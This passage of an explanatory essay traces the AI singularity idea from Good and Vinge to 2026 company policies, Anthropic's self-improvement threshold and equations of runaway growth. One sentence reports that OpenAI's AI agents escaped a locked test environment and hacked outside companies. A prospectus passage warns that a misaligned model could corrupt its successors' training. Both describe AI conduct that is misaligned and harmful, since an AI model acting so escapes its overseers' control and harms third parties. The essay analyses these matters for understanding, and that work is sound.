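# Whether talk of an AI singularity has moved from science fiction into serious forecasting

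## What a singularity means and where the idea came from

A technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to predict or control. In most versions, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI) good enough at AI research to build its own successors. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a graphed equation goes towards infinity and stops giving useful results, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. Physicists' models put such a point at the centre of a black hole.

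For decades most people met the idea of a singularity in novels or futurists' books. In 2026 it also appears in AI companies' policies, economics papers and numerical forecasts. To judge whether that change is real, readers need to know that people use the word for conflicting claims, and that the idea's history is less purely literary than many assume.

### Three claims that share a word

In 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted talk of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one. He was writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

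Yudkowsky's first example was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that change keeps accelerating because technology helps people make more technology. On this view, anyone who expects the next thirty years to bring about as much change as the last thirty will guess too low. The strong form adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive.

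Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, claims that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that the future will become different in kind once technology improves on those brains. The strong version of this claim is that nobody can foresee anything past that point. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, a person has to play as well as it does, and by the same reasoning people cannot work out what a much more intelligent machine would do.

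The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that in turn produces greater intelligence. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process grows like a nuclear chain reaction until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky complained that people mix these ideas together. Their modest claims support each other, but their strong ones conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 contradicts Vinge, who thinks such a prediction is impossible, and Good, whose machines would have outpaced that trend long before then.

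The three claims also need different evidence. A chart showing that AI progress is accelerating would support Kurzweil's claim, but it would not be enough to confirm Good's loop, because more money and more researchers can also accelerate progress. Testing for the loop requires knowing how much AI contributes to AI research and whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder to find. The strong form of Vinge's claim rules out forecasts of what happens after the change, but it still allows forecasts of when the change begins, such as the one Vinge made.

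The philosopher David Chalmers drew the lines a little differently. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable results), a core sense (Good's explosion) and a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence really do go to infinity. The strict sense sounds absurd, but a short piece of arithmetic lies behind it. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and suppose the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

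2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and accepts that physical limits rule out an infinite number of doublings. But he replies that human thought is probably far from those limits, so the process could continue for a long way before it stopped. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each one took twice as much work as the one before, the researchers' extra speed would only offset the extra work, every doubling would take two years, and growth would be ordinary exponential growth.

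### The vocabulary of forecasts

An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. This can happen without an intelligence explosion, though writers often treat the two as the same thing. A company could hand most of its research to AI and still see only steady progress if the remaining discoveries got harder as quickly as the AI got better at making them.

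Intelligence explosions can also involve more or less of the economy. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes them by what AI has to improve. In a software explosion, which other writers call a software-only singularity, better algorithms are enough, without more or better chips. An AI-technology explosion also requires AI to improve chip design, and a full-stack explosion requires it to improve chip production as well. Forethought expects AI to automate the software work first. Delays there are shortest because the slow step is training a new model, whereas producing more chips requires building factories.

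Very fast change might not require an intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set aside the software feedback loop and assumed that growth in computing power stops soon and gains in algorithms slow down. They still expected roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. Kurzweil's general claim would then hold without Good's mechanism, at least in software.

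*Takeoff* is the period between AI that roughly matches people and AI far beyond them. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the term, instead defined a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A two-year takeoff is therefore slow by the first definition and moderate by Bostrom's, though almost anyone outside the field would call it alarmingly fast. This makes the predicted number of months or years more informative than the label. The speed of a takeoff also doesn't show what caused it. AI self-improvement could begin gradually, and human researchers could in principle make a sudden leap by chance, without help from AI.

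A takeoff starts at *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and ends at *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Both definitions leave open which people to compare against and whether the work includes running a laboratory or only answering questions about one. Chalmers set a low bar for his first stage, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. His second stage was a machine more intelligent than any human, and his last was superintelligence, at least as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. A date for the first stage is little help in predicting when AI would meet a definition that requires it to do every job better than specialists. Chalmers also conceded that his stages assume people, mice and machines can be placed on a single scale, which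 is open to dispute.

### Mathematicians and novelists before 1983

The idea of a singularity is usually said to have started in fiction and spread from there, and fiction did explore it early. In *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler imagined machines gaining the upper hand over people. In John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution", machines design ever better machines, more than 25 years before Good described the same mechanism in a lecture. Chalmers calls the story perhaps the most notable antecedent of the intelligence explosion argument.

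Scientists were discussing the prospect before most of the novels that people now associate with it were written. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

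The word "singularity" first appears, in something like its present use, in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Stanislaw Ulam wrote it about his friend and fellow mathematician von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, who had died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

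People have based a lot on that one sentence, which is a paraphrase, from memory, of an undated conversation. It doesn't mention thinking machines, a mechanism or a date, and Vinge later remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind. In a less quoted passage of the same memoir, Ulam found most of von Neumann's guesses about the lead-up to the Second World War and its military course amazingly correct. But von Neumann also thought another calamity was extremely likely soon after the war, and it did not happen.

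Good supplied the missing mechanism, which he described three times in six years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could design an even better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. He said the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, written for a volume of scientists' speculations, Good (1962) described steps toward an "explosive" development in science, meaning one far faster than any before. The first step was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the equivalent of the baby Newton. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger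 and more economical one. Good's guess for the date, offered "for what it is worth", was 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might never reach the level of gifted people, but thought this unlikely.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) came next and is the version usually cited. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good now thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, probably with a very large artificial neural network.

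Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously. He wrote that remarks which might look fanciful to others seemed to him "very real and urgent". He also defended speculating, arguing that a field needs more of it in its early stages than when it is mature. The founding text of the explosion argument is therefore an academic statistician's paper, mostly about memory, meaning and networks of neurons, and he openly drew some of its boldness from science fiction.

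### Vinge, Kurzweil and the popular singularity

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* entry lists Vinge as both a mathematics professor at San Diego State University until 2000 and the author of *True Names* (1981), an early vision of cyberspace, and several novels that won major prizes. He introduced "singularity" in its current sense in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity".

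The idea gave Vinge a practical problem as a novelist. If a writer cannot imagine minds greater than human ones, he soon cannot write about a plausible future. His 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* avoids the problem by leaving the event out. In the Long Now Foundation's summary, the characters are isolated from time inside devices called "bobbles" and come out to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. The book's mystery is what happened to everyone. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) instead changes the physics, dividing the galaxy into zones that limit how intelligent anything can become, which leaves room for heroes with human-level minds.

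A year later he made the case in non-fiction, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. So that the date wouldn't depend on when the paper was read, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Besides AI, he thought that large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain.

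Vinge quoted both Ulam and Good. He thought Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not followed up its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not remain anyone's tool. Vinge also described what should happen if he was wrong. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it, and no machine would ever "wake up."

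Vinge's list of sources shows that the idea came from both fiction and nonfiction. Nine of the thirty numbered entries are stories or novels, including two of his own and one that the physicist Hannes Alfvén wrote under a pseudonym. The list also includes works on robotics, evolution, neural computation and the philosophy of mind. Vinge thought that science fiction writers had felt the problem first because their job was to extrapolate technology in detail, and they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

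The claim that the idea began as fiction is therefore about half right. A 1932 story described the mechanism first. Mathematicians and a statistician then turned it into an argument, and a mathematician who wrote novels named it and popularized it.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word to a much larger audience. Kurzweil charted many technologies over long periods, argued that they improve exponentially, and extended the curves to human-level AI around the end of the 2020s and a singularity in 2045. He thought these trends made the singularity predictable, whereas Vinge expected a runaway that might surprise even the researchers who set it off. The book also led many scientists to associate the word with promises of transcendence.

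### What AI researchers thought in 2009

The clearest record of the field's reaction comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers. In 2008 its president commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI, and AAAI's published description of the task listed Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity among the topics to consider. The study panel had 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz. Many of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

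The chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, published an interim report that August. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One group of panelists thought the public, science fiction writers and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer problems such as privacy and the criminal use of AI. The group suggested that AI researchers explain to outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

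This was the mainstream view, held by people well placed to judge, but they held it during a slow period for AI. Horvitz and Selman contrasted their meeting with that of the biologists, who had faced a burst of new discoveries. They wrote that AI scientists openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing, and they attributed the sense of urgency to non-experts, mentioning Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it.

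The panel was sceptical but did not dismiss the idea entirely. Its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted work on a better definition of "intelligence explosion", including the different forms it might take, because they thought nobody could estimate its likelihood without one.

When a 2012 book reprinted the report by Horvitz and Selman, the engineer Itamar Arel thought it reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. Arel saw deep learning, then a niche, as promising, and warned that simply dismissing human-level machine intelligence might prove a historic mistake. Institutional doubt has continued, but about a different question. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* summarises a March 2025 AAAI report in which 76% of 475 researchers thought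 that scaling up existing AI methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question covered only one route to AGI, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect an intelligence explosion by another route.

Philosophers had mostly ignored the subject. Chalmers blamed its "highly speculative flavor" for keeping academics away. He regretted this, and set out Good's reasoning as a formal argument whose premises opponents could challenge one at a time. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press four years later, focused less on whether machines would overtake people than on how quickly it might happen and whether anybody could stay in control. It compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. By then the idea had a respectable literature but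 very few numerical estimates.

### What makes a forecast serious

A serious forecast defines its event precisely enough that someone can later judge whether it happened and score the forecast. It also gives a probability or a range of dates and shows how the forecaster arrived at them. These criteria are a better test than the forecaster's respectability, since professors and novelists can both speculate or make careful predictions.

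The early texts do unevenly by this standard:

| Text | Event | Date or probability | Method | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam, 1958 | An "essential singularity", undefined | None | None | No |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines, then explosive progress in science | 1978, as a guess | Comparison with brains | Roughly |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far beyond any person in all intellectual activities | More likely than not before the century's end | An argument for the explosion, no calculation behind the date | Yes |
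| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030, no probability | Mainly hardware trends | Mostly |
| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | An explosion that some panelists wanted to define better | "Low likelihood", no date | Expert discussion, reasons not set out | No |
| Chalmers, 2010 | AI at least as intelligent as an average human | Over one-half before 2100; a surprise within three decades | Personal judgement from the history of AI | Yes, given an agreed measure |

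The sober panel did worse on this test than the speculators. Its "low likelihood" came without a date or a definition, so nobody can ever mark it right or wrong, whereas Good and Vinge made forecasts that could fail. A forecast that passes the test is worth checking but may still be wrong, since a precise number can rest on a weak argument. That is why the requirement to show a method matters, and the early forecasts met that requirement least well.

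People also confuse three judgements about a singularity: that it deserves to be taken seriously, that it is likely, and that someone has shown it will happen. Chalmers argued that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion justified thinking hard about it, but said in the same article that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. The AAAI panel took the idea seriously enough to review it and concluded that it was unlikely. A company that writes a policy for self-improving AI, or a government that funds research on it, shows only that it takes the possibility seriously. Judging how likely a singularity is requires probabilities from people with some record of accurate forecasts.

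The last judgement requires much more evidence. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about the future of AI are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the technology itself. That describes the older disputes well, since Kurzweil and the 2009 panel could look at the same computers and disagree about what to infer from history. It fits Good's mechanism less well, because researchers can measure parts of the loop, namely how much faster AI makes the work of building the next AI and whether that speed-up grows from one generation to the next. To show that an explosion had begun, they would need evidence of both the speed-up and its growth, along with reason to think that a shortage of chips, experiments or ideas would not soon stop that growth.

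## Who now treats a singularity as a real possibility

The sceptical panel of 2009 described the intelligence explosion mainly as a worry of people outside the field. By the end of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies, more than a thousand of their employees and a group of scientists advising governments had all publicly discussed it or something close to it. Their statements are better evidence of what they believe when mistakes have serious consequences, because people then take more care. A blogger risks almost nothing by being wrong, while people who sign an open letter put their names in front of their employers. An official report has to satisfy contributors who disagree, a published policy gives outsiders something to hold a company to, and a false statement in a securities filing can end in court.

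### Essays and interviews

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) on his personal blog on 10 June 2025. The post began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." (An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can get back out.) Altman thought humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that the experience had so far been less weird than it ought to be.

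Altman describes a gradual singularity. TechRadar quoted his line that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and noted how hard he worked to present progress as a gentle curve. His view is much closer to Kurzweil's smooth exponential growth than to Vinge's idea of a point beyond which the future can't be predicted. His opening claim that the takeoff has started can't be tested, because he doesn't say what we would observe if it hadn't.

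Readers who agreed on little else saw Altman's essay as persuasion. The newsletter article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* took it seriously but called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was harsher, and compared many of his statements to sales pitches or a teenager's first science fiction novel. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine. Mowshowitz thought that by default it would not be.

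In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave at least a 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His forecast is more specific than Altman's essay because it includes an event, a date and a probability. However, it covers recursive self-improvement, not whether an explosion would follow.

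A month later Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published some of the reasoning on Anthropic's website. According to their figures, reported by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark said that AI could not yet build its successors unaided, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". They also wanted the industry to be ready to pause. Scientific American covered the post under a heading that said critics were not convinced, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether it was more marketing hype.

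The subject has also reached readers who don't follow AI companies. In November 2026, Croxton (2026) told Defense One's military audience in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. Headlines like that are good evidence only that the subject is getting attention.

### A letter from employees and a report for governments

On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies building the most advanced models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms. Willison (2026) noted 1,324 signers by 2 August, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief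 executive, also signed.

The signers asked only that the US government help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a one-in-twenty chance could readily sign that. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in similarly conditional language. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI might at some point speed up the development of frontier models so much that the world would need to pace it.

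Some signers may also have had a more immediate danger in mind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traced the events before the letter. The most recent came one week earlier, when OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. An employee could find that alarming without having any view about a singularity. The signers were also self-selected, and their companies employ many times more people than signed, so the letter can't show what the typical AI researcher thinks.

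The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official scientific position. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026 and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short; continue at its recent rate; or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Calling a path plausible commits the contributors to very little. Still, the 2009 panel was sceptical, whereas this report presents AI speeding up AI research, the first step in the mechanism, as something governments should plan for.

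### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026, Amodei went further than the letter, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models to give work on preventing harm time to catch up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer. He expected progress to feel fast even with the slowdown.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the appeal into legislative proposals. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. The most unusual proposal would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the waiting rule a "speed limit" on recursive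 self-improvement and reported that a 14-day version was already in force inside Anthropic.

The rule responds directly to Good's loop, because a fixed wait sets a minimum length for every cycle. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four cycles a year, however capable its models became. The rule makes sense only to people who think the cycle could otherwise get much shorter.

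Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself. The charge has some force, because testing and resident evaluators would cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a rule that slows every company helps the leader stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was in the lead, and preparing to sell shares, when Amodei first called for a slowdown. But the waiting rule would first restrict the company with the strongest models. Karpf's objection was different from Sacks's. Even granting for argument's sake that Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf argued that AI companies should not write or police their own rules. Both criticisms concern who should hold power and don't address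 whether AI is in fact speeding up AI research.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has also written the possibility into a policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will watch for dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, summarised its two conditions. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained, Anthropic meets the threshold when:

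1. it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research; and
2. the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The policy's threshold is an acceleration of at least 2x, with AI as the likely cause. Anthropic compares the present with the *fastest* earlier period, so an ordinary good year should not meet that threshold. The condition about AI excludes a company that doubled its pace simply by buying chips more quickly. "Plausibly" is a much lower standard than proof, and "expects" means that a forecast about models nobody has built yet can be enough.

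A company could, however, meet the threshold without an intelligence explosion. Suppose its models had never gained more than 10 points a year on some scale of ability, and AI help raised that to 20. The company would meet the threshold even if the gain then stayed at 20 points every year. In an explosion, the yearly gain would itself keep growing, to 40 points and then 80. A policy that waited for that pattern might react too late, which is a good reason to set the threshold early, but crossing it would be weaker evidence of an explosion than its name suggests.

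### What Anthropic told investors

In June 2026, after Favaro and Clark's post started an argument about hype, the Miami Herald suggested a way to tell whether the warning was real. Anthropic would soon have to publish a prospectus, and the newspaper said the warning was real if the language about slowing down got past the lawyers and bankers into the risk section.

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a report in Fortune, also quoted a passage on the company's growing dependence on Claude, which writes a large and rising share of its code and increasingly performs its research, including safety research. A misaligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what its makers intended) could therefore corrupt the training of later models.

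A week later Anthropic amended the filing to add its third-quarter results and new language about its threshold. The company said its internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" the definition, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not designated any current model as over the threshold and was still assessing the data. It also notes that the filing does not explain what evidence led the company to this view. Because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, "may imminently meet" differs little from "has met", and Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

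The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translated the amendment's new passage at length. In it, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past failed to spot large increases in the speed of its research promptly, and might again notice only afterwards. The company added that it did not expect to be able to let Claude design successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision, and that it was considering policy changes to keep people in control.

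The warning about acceleration therefore passed the Miami Herald's test, but the promise to slow down passed only partly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October version closely and concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

### The word that most documents avoid

Most of the discussion in these texts does not use the word "singularity." Anthropic writes of recursive self-improvement and accelerated progress, OpenAI of AI acceleration, and the employees of pacing. Altman does use the word, but he describes something slower and milder than the process Anthropic's policy is meant to detect. Among official sources, an exception is the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whose chart of economic scenarios includes separate lines for the singularity.

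Part of the explanation may be that the word still sounds like fiction. *What is the technological singularity?*, an undated explainer by Mucci on IBM's website, says the concept is for now "relegated to science fiction". It calls the singularity purely theoretical and lists obstacles such as heat in chips and the energy needed to train models. A general introduction for customers is weak evidence of what specialists think, but it does show that a large technology company was comfortable placing the idea in science fiction. Journalists still make the association too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, described the prospectus as a collision between Wall Street legal language and what some see as "Silicon Valley sci-fi".

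Documents that avoid the word "singularity" also make a narrower claim. A company can say that AI is speeding up its research without saying that the process will run away or that nobody can foresee the result. Counting every such document as an endorsement of the singularity would overstate the shift, and counting only those that use the term would understate it about as badly.

### What the companies stand to gain

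The obvious objection to this evidence is that dramatic claims are good for business. A company that says its product may soon build its own successor is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic had a large financial interest in giving that impression. Rijo's figures from the amended filing show an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter and about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Those sums make sense only if AI revenue keeps growing enormously. Mowshowitz read recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, with Anthropic telling investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to "close the loop".

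One reply is that companies have more legal reason to be accurate in a securities filing than in a press release. The Securities Act of 1933, under which Anthropic filed, allows investors to sue over a registration statement that misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep it from misleading. But the law also encourages companies to warn too much, because they may have to pay shareholders if they kept quiet about a disaster that happens, and have little to fear from them if they warn of one that doesn't. By Axios' count, Anthropic's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's when it went public, and Mills reminded readers that every company has to list its risks. No official checks the predictions either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover, as such filings do, that no regulator has passed judgment on the accuracy of the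 prospectus.

Liability is a good reason to believe that Anthropic has internal estimates pointing towards the threshold, because inventing them would mean making a false statement about a present fact. It is a much weaker reason to think the estimates are right.

The other reply is that some of these statements could hurt the companies making them. Meeting the threshold would bring extra safety requirements, as Rijo noted. Telling investors that the company missed earlier jumps in its own speed makes it look less competent, and a legal waiting period would slow Anthropic's most valuable work. Salesmanship alone explains these statements poorly, though it explains the cheerful parts of Altman's essay rather well. The best explanation for the whole record is that executives believe AI is starting to accelerate AI research and also profit when investors believe it.

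Anthropic's spending is consistent with treating a singularity as a real possibility, but a firm that expected only strong ordinary growth in demand for Claude would also sign large contracts for chips. Some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments regardless of customer demand, according to Mills, so the company is risking money it cannot easily get back.

All this shows that the discussion has moved beyond science fiction. People who take an intelligence explosion seriously now run some of the companies that build AI, and have put the mechanism into a policy and a prospectus. But sincere forecasts can still be wrong. Von Neumann had no product to sell, and his forecast of another post-war calamity failed. The number of believers is also weak evidence, since the 1,324 signers of the letter work for a handful of firms, read each other's essays and see much of the same internal data,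 which could mislead them all.

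## Theoretical models of runaway improvement

Good's feedback loop runs away only if each gain in AI ability leads to the next in less time than the previous one took. Chalmers stated this condition in words, economists have put it into equations, and several groups have tried to measure the quantity that determines whether it holds. Most of their central estimates are close to the threshold between a runaway and a slowdown.

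### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers built his formal version of Good's argument on his three stages of machine intelligence, which he labelled AI (average human level), AI+ (above any person) and AI++ (superintelligence). The steps are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument could hold on a much slower timetable than AI companies now discuss. A philosopher who heard him present it complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers would not define any of the three terms, but the published article does define them.

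Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a simple lack of interest. Chalmers kept the term narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if defeaters included everything that could prevent a singularity.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Neither argument shows which method will work, and he admitted that every path tried so far had proved surprisingly hard.

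The second premise depends on people building the first AI with what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible because, as he pointed out, doing it better does not produce geniuses. Making a brain simulation more accurate also stops helping once the copy is faithful. Machine learning is extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

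The explosion comes in the third premise, which restates Good's loop. It requires what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also described how the thesis might fail, with a 10% gain in intelligence leading to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be more intelligent than the one before it, but none would ever be more than about 21% above the starting point.

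Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to runaway improvement. He answered that small differences in ability among people seem to make large differences in what they design. For example, Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence because it compares people who face the same unsolved problems, so it can't show how much harder the remaining problems become after people like Turing have solved the easier ones.

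Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offered a version that doesn't need the concept of intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying ability, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. But programming might improve explosively while the ability to solve scientific or social problems lagged behind.

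Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to continue. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he said he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis. Economists now focus on it, under another name, in the growth models they apply to AI.

### The argument as an equation

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let E be research effort. A simple model of progress is:

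growth rate of S = k × E^a ÷ S^b

The constant k sets the starting pace. The exponent a measures the returns to effort. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth, and if a is lower, growth less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does it, E depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting S in place of E gives:

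growth rate of S = k × S^(a − b)

If a is larger than b, the growth rate rises as S rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate. If a is smaller, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls. Researchers usually combine the exponents into a single number, r = a/b, so the growth rate rises only if r exceeds 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains r as the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. When r exceeds 1, each doubling of efficiency adds more than enough research effort to produce the next.

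The equation adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a similar model. Solomonoff's sum, in which infinitely many doublings fit into four years, is the special case where a is 1 and b is 0.

Less generous values can give a runaway too. Suppose a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, so r = 1.2. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If the first takes three months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

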